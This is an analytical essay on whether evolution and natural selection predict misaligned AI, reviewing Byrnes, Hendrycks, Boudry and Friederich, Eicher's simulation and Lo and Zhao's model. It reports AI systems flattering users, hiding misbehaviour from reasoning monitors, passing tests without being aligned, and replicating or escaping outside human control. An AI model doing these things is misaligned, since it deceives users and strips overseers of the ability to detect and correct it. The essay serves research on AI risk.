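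The story answers part of Pope's objection, because Ev designed the rewards people learned from and was still surprised by what they learned. But it is fiction, and what makes it persuasive is real human history, which happened only once. Programmers also have tools that Ev lacked. Byrnes doubts that testing before release can give much confidence, since people can't predict what humanity will want in future despite all they know about humanity. He takes supervision during use more seriously. A company can check on its AI every day, whereas Ev didn't check on humans for 100,000 years.

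The optimists whom Byrnes reviews also argue that knowing what one wants is usually easier than knowing how to get it. Someone can oppose engineering a plague without knowing how to do it. An AI that learned people's preferences could therefore apply them to things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes thinks this could work while people stay closely involved. He is mostly pessimistic about systems that keep generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without people, because each round brings options that the original training never covered. In January 2025 he thought publicly available models did very little of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine has since done it with its own code, though people still chose the tests.

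Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. If intelligent species commonly stopped reproducing, he says, we should find traces of them, such as the ruins of cities built by early relatives of elephants. The absence of ruins is weak evidence, however, because we would also expect it if no earlier species ever got as far as building cities. In that case humans are the only example, and their history isn't over.

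Selection still acts on people who have contraception, so birth rates may not keep falling. Suppose 1% of people had an inherited wish for large families and left twice as many children as everyone else. If every child inherited the wish, their descendants would make up half the population after about seven generations. Real inheritance is much less exact than this.

Whether Ev, a fictional designer who stands in for evolution, would mind if people gave up DNA depends on what she wanted. Byrnes calls such questions stupid, since Ev is fictional and any of several goals would have led her to design the same humans. Unlike evolution, a company that trains an AI usually has a stated goal, at least in outline, to check the result against.

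### Fitness as a measure

Some critics go further and deny that evolution optimised humans for fitness at all. They argue that selection favours particular traits in particular environments, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

Suppose, for example, that in woods blackened by smoke, each dark moth leaves 6 surviving offspring and each light moth leaves 5, and that offspring have their parent's colour. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths make up 86% of the population after ten generations. Then the smoke clears, and light moths leave 6 offspring while dark moths leave 5. After ten more generations, half of the moths are light again. The fitter moths spread in every generation, yet the population is back where it began. A breeder who kept dark moths and then light ones would have produced the same figures without breeding for fitness.

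On this account, selection favoured a liking for sweet food, a desire for sex and care for children, and most people still have all three. People sometimes choose other things over children because selection also favoured other desires. If so, human evolution is mildly reassuring about AI, because people largely kept the traits that selection favoured, and developers can reward the same trait throughout training.

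The best reply is that survival and reproduction, rather than chance, explain both changes in the moths' colours. Dark moths spread in dark woods because birds ate fewer of them, and light moths spread later for the same reason. The breeder's moths, by contrast, had high fitness only because she preferred their colour. The argument from contraception also depends on the old desires persisting while their results change, which is what happened to the desire for sex.

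The proposal is right that fitness is a measure and not a goal. This does not overturn the modest conclusion, but it weakens the strong one, because evolution never consistently favoured any single trait and so is poor evidence about a training process that does. AI training varies in how consistently it favours particular traits. For example, OpenAI combined several reward signals for GPT-4o and changed the mixture between updates.

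### Dogs

Dog breeding may be a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection is. Breeders choose which behaviour to favour and the conditions in which dogs show it, as developers choose rewards and training examples. People bred dogs partly to live safely with humans, and dogs generally do. Breeding should therefore be judged by whether dogs behave as breeders intended, rather than by how widely they spread their genes. Gradient-based training should be even more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every weight after every batch, while a breeder has to wait for a suitable puppy.

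The comparison also avoids a weakness of the human case, because here somebody did have a goal. It also differs from open competition among AI systems, which might favour selfish systems regardless of what any developer wanted.

But dogs have never had the power to act on their preferences against their owners' wishes. A dog that loves its owner and a dog that loves being fed and played with behave much the same while the owner controls the food and the door. If it were far more capable, the second dog might replace its owner with someone who played with it all day. Breeders have selected among behaviours they could see, in animals that were easy to supervise, so the friendliness of dogs is weak evidence of which of these preferences breeding produced.

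A defender could answer that breeders would raise intelligence slowly and keep only the friendly dogs at each stage, and that developers could do the same with AI. This would help as long as the breeders' test of friendliness kept working. But a dog clever enough to recognise the test could pass it without being friendly, and breeders would then be selecting for the ability to pass the test. The case for breeding would therefore depend on the quality of the test, and the history of dog breeding would provide little evidence about that.

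### How often it happens in neural networks

Human evolution is good evidence for the modest conclusion, since one clear case is enough to show that something can happen. A participant in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* also concludes that a model trained on a reward won't necessarily aim to maximise it, or even know what it is. The participant adds that other examples would work as well for anyone who finds evolution distracting, and the two-weight chatbot is one such example.

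Humans are a single case from a different process, so they can't show how often this happens. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, a character called Simplicia objects that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time and generally get what they trained for. This is true, but most of the evidence comes from conditions similar to training, where the two-weight chatbot would also look perfect. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. That seems fair about the strong conclusion, which is a claim about how often this happens and how severe it is.

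The relevant experiments would train many networks on a known reward, then test them in situations where that reward no longer occurs together with the things that usually accompany it. Researchers would have to vary the training method, the range of examples and the size of the network.

Brennan and colleagues got an early result of this kind from small networks they trained in 2026. The network that best kept the strict rules in familiar situations broke one 69% of the time when a request was more valuable than any in its training. Another network, which had the same simulated evaluators but learned to predict their rewards, broke a rule only 9% of the time in that situation.

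So obedience in familiar conditions was a poor guide to behaviour in an unfamiliar one, as the evolution argument would lead us to expect. But the size of the problem depended heavily on the training method, and this can't be predicted from the argument. These networks had two inputs and two possible actions, so it would be hard to justify saying they wanted anything. The same test on language models would be more informative, provided the models didn't recognise it as a test. If failures became rarer as trainers added more varied examples, that would support Pope's view. If failures became more common in more capable models despite such examples, that would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view than the example of contraception.

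## Competition among AI systems: does selection favour selfish ones?

A developer may train an AI system well and still lose customers to a rival whose system behaves worse. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that such competition will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it. He means literally that AI systems are becoming a population under natural selection, whereas the dispute over contraception used human evolution as an analogy for training.

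### Hendrycks's premises

The argument's two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks supports the first by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

AI systems will vary because their owners want different things from them and restrict them more or less strictly. For example, one company may tell its agent not to break the law, while another may only tell its agent not to get caught breaking it.

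Traits will carry over because developers build new systems from old ones. Hendrycks counts copying and imitation as ways this happens. He also counts training from scratch, because developers still reuse the designs and training data that worked before.

Accuracy and low cost help some AI systems spread more than others, but Hendrycks thinks less welcome traits do too. A system may spread because it appears useful when it isn't, because it is so embedded in a firm's daily work that nobody wants to switch it off, or because it gains resources and influence that help it do what its owner asked.

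For selection to make AI systems selfish, competition must also favour selfish traits over considerate ones. Hendrycks thinks it will, because an agent with weaker limits has more options. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a company £10,000, inspectors catch it 5% of the time, and the fine is £100,000. The expected fine is £5,000, so an agent that takes the shortcut earns on average £5,000 more each time than one that obeys the law. If companies copy whichever agents earn the most, agents that take the shortcut will spread. Doubling either the fine or the chance of getting caught would remove their advantage.

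Hendrycks also argues that competition has already weakened safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning systems later did much better than such programs, although people can't inspect their reasoning in the same way. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the newer systems are more selfish.

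### What "selfish" means here

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it has any motive. His example from biology is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and the fluke can reach the animal's liver. The fluke need not have planned this to count as selfish. Similarly, an AI system that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed can count as selfish even if it has no idea what a human is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is helping engineers build more intelligent systems that people find harder to interpret.

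This broad definition makes it easier to conclude that selection favours selfish systems, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming. A cash machine that replaced a bank clerk would fit much of the definition. For humanity to lose control, the systems that spread would also have to deceive people, seek power or resist being switched off. Hendrycks gives separate reasons to expect such behaviour, but he acknowledges in an appendix that selfishness in his sense doesn't necessarily involve power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent might spread its traits better by giving resources to many similar agents than by keeping them for itself.

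### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But people have bred many kinds of dog to be docile, and have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so selection favoured obedience.

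The usual test of domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other language models in the wild.

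They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. They say he uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI, but then predicts selfishness from what happens in nature, where no one guides selection. Hendrycks partly anticipated this objection. He says that people's choices are often the result of competition, so a company that breeds a more competitive AI is not really in control. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

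What people can see when they select AI systems, and what they reward, matters more than whether the systems are called "domesticated". Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could select the most lethal weapons, and some breeders have selected for aggression in dogs.

They also agree with Hendrycks about feral AI systems, which would copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for resources. Over many generations, this would probably produce systems that tried to preserve themselves. They add that selection still might not be blind, because intelligent systems might plan their own successors. This is only mildly reassuring, because such planning would protect people only if it took their interests into account.

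A clever system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. That is correct, but selfishness could arise without being selected for. Training could produce a selfish system by accident, as it accidentally made GPT-4o flatter users, and people might then fail to detect and remove it.

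### When people choose badly

Competition has sometimes made dangerous technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where passengers cared about crashes, regulators set standards, and airlines advertised their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became much safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

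These industries had advantages that AI may lack. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system can do harm in many ways, and its developers often can't explain its behaviour. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge both differences, but reply that breeders selected successfully without knowing anything about DNA, though a crop such as the potato sometimes turned poisonous.

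The potato example seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. Breeders selected for other traits and unintentionally produced poisonous potatoes. The people who ate them soon found out. Plane crashes are also hard to miss, and passengers have a strong interest in avoiding them. But someone whose AI agent misleads a third party may never hear about it, and may even profit from it.

Haste makes selection more likely to favour bad traits. After a short trial, people selected a GPT-4o update that flattered users, then withdrew it within days because the flattery was obvious. Hendrycks expects it to be much harder to withdraw systems that companies and public services have come to depend on.

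Competition can also spread a trait that most developers rightly reject. Suppose nine of ten equally large developers reject a trait that makes a system's user numbers grow 5% faster each month. The tenth developer's share of users rises from 10% to about 26% after two years and 67% after five. If customers punished the trait, so that the tenth developer's numbers grew 5% more slowly, its share would fall to about 3% after two years. Both outcomes meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, so we can't use those conditions to predict which will happen.

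### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates the selection of AI models by their test scores alone. Each model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a true value v, which is how much good it does in the world, and an alignment signal a, which is how well it scores on a test. A belief is called "deceptive" if it does harm but scores well (v below 0 and a above 0), and the term does not imply any intention to deceive.

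In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation ρ between them. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0), about 17% at ρ = 0.5, 10% at ρ = 0.8, and zero if the test is perfect.

Each test question activates a few beliefs at random, and a model's fitness F is roughly the average signal of the activated beliefs. Models leave copies in proportion to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection. If one model scores 0.2 more than another, it leaves on average 1.2 times as many copies at β = 1 and 20 times as many at β = 15. A belief's true value has no direct effect on copying.

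Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. The final test scores were nearly the same, between 0.39 and 0.43, whatever the quality of the test. But with a useless test, the average true value ended at about zero and 35% of beliefs were deceptive. With a perfect test, the average true value reached 0.40 and no deceptive beliefs remained. A developer looking only at scores couldn't have told these populations apart. Stronger selection made the population settle faster but barely changed where it settled.

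The rise from 25% to 35% happened because selection keeps high-scoring beliefs whether or not they are harmful, and when the test is useless, about half of them are harmful. Harmful beliefs with low scores became rarer at the same time, so selection made the remaining harmful beliefs harder to detect without making the average model more harmful.

A second version draws beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs score equally well on average, and neutral ones score worse. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, 32% were counted as deceptive at the end. Eicher finds this troubling, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 10% covers only the deceptive cluster, while the 32% covers every harmful belief with a good score, including some from the other clusters. If the remaining 90% were half benign and half neutral, removing every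 neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to 18%.

Later versions add mutation, which replaces some of a model's beliefs with new ones. They also change the tests over time, and new questions can target beliefs that are common among successful models or associated with bad outcomes. Eicher reports that only the combination of mutation, changing tests and an improving evaluator significantly reduced deception without lowering test scores. Mutation probably helps by supplying better beliefs for selection to favour.

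The simulation included no language models, and it unrealistically assumes that a model's true value never affects whether it is copied, although customers do notice some harm. It still fills a gap in the debate about domestication. It shows that harmful traits can spread in a simulation where humans control all the reproduction and no model starts out selfish or schemes, if the test can't distinguish those traits from good ones.

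### The exchange over evolvable AI

Biologists took up the question in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines which systems reproduce.

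The researchers think AI agents may soon meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced their paper. Müller warned that evolving systems would be "particularly hard to control". They might adapt quickly, according to the news site Stuff, because a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them and add it to itself. Bacteria similarly take up genes from other bacteria, but without predicting which abilities they need. Stuff also says that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, though a system might still escape that control.

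In a letter titled *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but objected that the paper overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry begin with the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

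This principle is a good argument for cheap precautions, such as recording which agents can start copies of themselves. It doesn't show that the danger is near, which was Boudry's point. It also doesn't settle whether an expensive precaution is worth the money, because that depends partly on how likely the damage is.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management. This assessment would examine the whole system around a model, as well as whether the model itself is capable, biased or deceptive.

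One possible threshold would be based on the average number of working copies that each copy starts, without human approval, before someone shuts it down. If the average is 0.8, 1,000 escaped copies dwindle to about 107 after ten rounds of copying. If it is 1.2, they grow to about 6,200. Regulators would also need to know whether copies pass on differences that affect this number, because without such differences the copies could spread but would not evolve.

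### When helping humans pays

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether selection could favour AI that benefits humans even if helping them leaves fewer resources for making copies. They extend the Brennan–Lo model of lineages that spread their risks. Each copy of an AI system either takes the aligned action, providing a service to humans that uses a fraction c of its resources, or the self-directed one, putting all its resources into replication. As before, all copies in a lineage share one probability, which here is the probability of choosing the aligned action.

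In each AI generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits every copy at once, such as a fault in their shared weights. Humans then restore aligned copies with probability s and self-directed copies with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also have some capacity to restore itself, h_A, which the model compares with the human capacity, h_H. If s is more than one half and humans provide no rewards between failures, selection favours this share of aligned actions:

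f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 as 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. The second term reduces that value because humans sometimes restore self-directed copies by mistake, and the third reduces it because the lineage can partly restore itself.

The table shows the share of aligned actions that selection favours if a failure happens in 5% of generations and the service uses 10% of a copy's resources.

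| Lineage's own capacity, relative to humans' | Humans 95% accurate | Humans 80% accurate | Humans 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| 10% | 34% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 20% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

Even when an AI lineage depends completely on humans, selection may not favour helping them. If humans restore copies regardless of how they behave, alignment only puts a lineage at a disadvantage. Helping humanity prosper doesn't change this, because a more prosperous humanity can support every lineage, including those that contributed nothing.

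Rewards between failures can make full alignment the best policy. If B is the reward as a fraction of a copy's normal output, the condition is (2s − 1)B ≥ c. With a cost c of 10%, humans who are 95% accurate (s = 0.95) need to offer about 11%, and humans who are 60% accurate need to offer 50%. Boudry and Friederich similarly expect customers and regulators to favour docile systems. The model supports this if the rewards are large enough and people can tell which systems help them.

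### How the advantage can disappear

Lineages may put resources into restoring themselves. At 95% accuracy, and with alignment using 10% of a lineage's resources, each unit put into alignment yields nine units of extra restoration by humans. Once a unit put into self-restoration yields more than nine, selection abruptly shifts to favour dropping alignment altogether. The lineage still uses about 4.5% of its output for protection, but none of that goes to humans.

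Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose humans can restore only a fixed total amount, and a lineage's own capacity starts at 10% of the human capacity available per copy. If the number of copies quadruples, the human capacity per copy falls to a quarter, so the lineage's own capacity becomes 40% of it. In the table, this lowers the favoured share from 34% to 2.5%. If the AI population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears permanently.

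Human willingness to oversee AI systems may disappear too. Lo and Zhao suppose that some people take on the burden of checking which copies were aligned, while others restore copies at random. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting aligned behaviour, people who check do worse than people who don't, and natural selection eventually eliminates them. If those who check keep enough of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people check. In their example, with checkers who are 95% accurate and a lineage that can't restore itself, about 54% of people must check before selection favours any alignment.

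The free-rider problem is real, but selection among humans is an odd way to model it. In the model, behaviour changes because some people have fewer children than others, and each generation lasts 25 to 30 years. A company that notices its rivals benefiting from its safety tests can cut its testing budget within a quarter. Oversight could therefore disappear much faster than in the model. It could also recover faster, for instance if a law made every company contribute.

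Partial alignment may also not be enough. If an aligned action does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and AI's influence on people can grow without limit, humans need more than half of actions to be aligned. The 34% in the table, for a lineage with 10% of the human capacity to restore AI systems, would then lead to human extinction in the model, provided that the AI population can outgrow humans without their help. But a lineage that can't restore itself needs humans after every failure, so it can't drive them to extinction if AI's influence has a limit and a shrinking human population can restore less.

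Chance also matters. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao let human restoration capacity grow with the human population. Two runs began in the same state, but humans flourished in one and declined towards zero in the other. The run in which humans flourished had five failures in the first human generation, while the other had one. The additional failures slowed the growth of AI and gave humans time to build up their capacity. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 such runs.

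Restricting misbehaving systems directly is only a partial answer. Weak penalties don't discourage self-directed behaviour, and very strong ones can make it more advantageous to fake compliance or evade the checks. In a 2025 experiment cited by Lo and Zhao, Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In the theory, alignment that depends on restrictions also erodes once the restrictions end, unless people continue to reward it.

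All these figures depend on copies choosing independently. If every copy in a lineage always chose the same action, mixing the two actions would no longer spread the risk. In the example with 95% accuracy, selection would then favour complete alignment in a lineage that couldn't restore itself, but no alignment in a lineage with 10% of the human capacity. Another assumption in the model is that humans restore copies according to what each one did. After a fault in shared weights, engineers would more likely repair the weights and restart every copy, so the self-directed ones would benefit as much as the others.

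### What people have observed

AI systems can spread by several routes, and evidence about one is not evidence about another.

| Route | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Shown | Partial, since a successor may share little except a name | Shown, but rarely traced to one trait |
| Copying of weights | Shown between versions, almost none between copies | Shown, and nearly perfect | Shown where people choose which version to copy |
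| Outputs reused as training data | Shown | Shown for some reasoning patterns | Shown where trainers select outputs by score |
| Self-replication without human approval | Not established over many generations | Possible by copying files | Not established |

Market share gives the clearest examples of differences in fitness. Hendrycks describes how Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, even though Microsoft prevented people from removing it. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so traits can pass between competitors. But speed and compatibility are traits that users want. The GPT-4o update is closer to what Hendrycks fears, because a trait that pleased users helped a worse model win a trial. Its success lasted only days, however. To find out whether a selfish trait helps a product spread, researchers would have to compare versions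 that differ only in that trait, such as how hard they make it to switch to a rival.

Copying weights adds almost no variation, so new variation has to come from retraining or editing. Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks for not saying where most of this variation would come from. The source matters because large, deliberate changes by engineers are very different from random mutations. In ordinary deployment, people also choose which weights to copy, which makes this a form of selective breeding.

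When developers train one model on another's outputs, traits can pass between unrelated lineages. Yue and colleagues found that such training gave models reasoning patterns their base models lacked. Boudry and Friederich argue that this sharing mixes lineages and weakens natural selection. Sharing may also make a bad trait harder to remove, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo the training other developers have already done on its outputs. Yue and colleagues didn't test whether selfish traits make a model's outputs more likely to be reused.

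Self-replication matters most for the feral scenario. The Darwin Gödel Machine had variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, but it ran inside a program that people had set up and could stop. Lo and Zhao cite work from 2024 and 2025 as documenting the emerging conditions for AI evolution, which is a weaker claim than saying that feral evolution has begun. Copying alone isn't enough for evolution. Most computer viruses copy themselves and some spread much further than others, but as Boudry and Friederich point out, they have no source of new variation. A convincing demonstration of feral evolution would have to show that, over several rounds of copying that nobody had approved, AI agents inherited differences from their parents and those differences changed how many copies they left.
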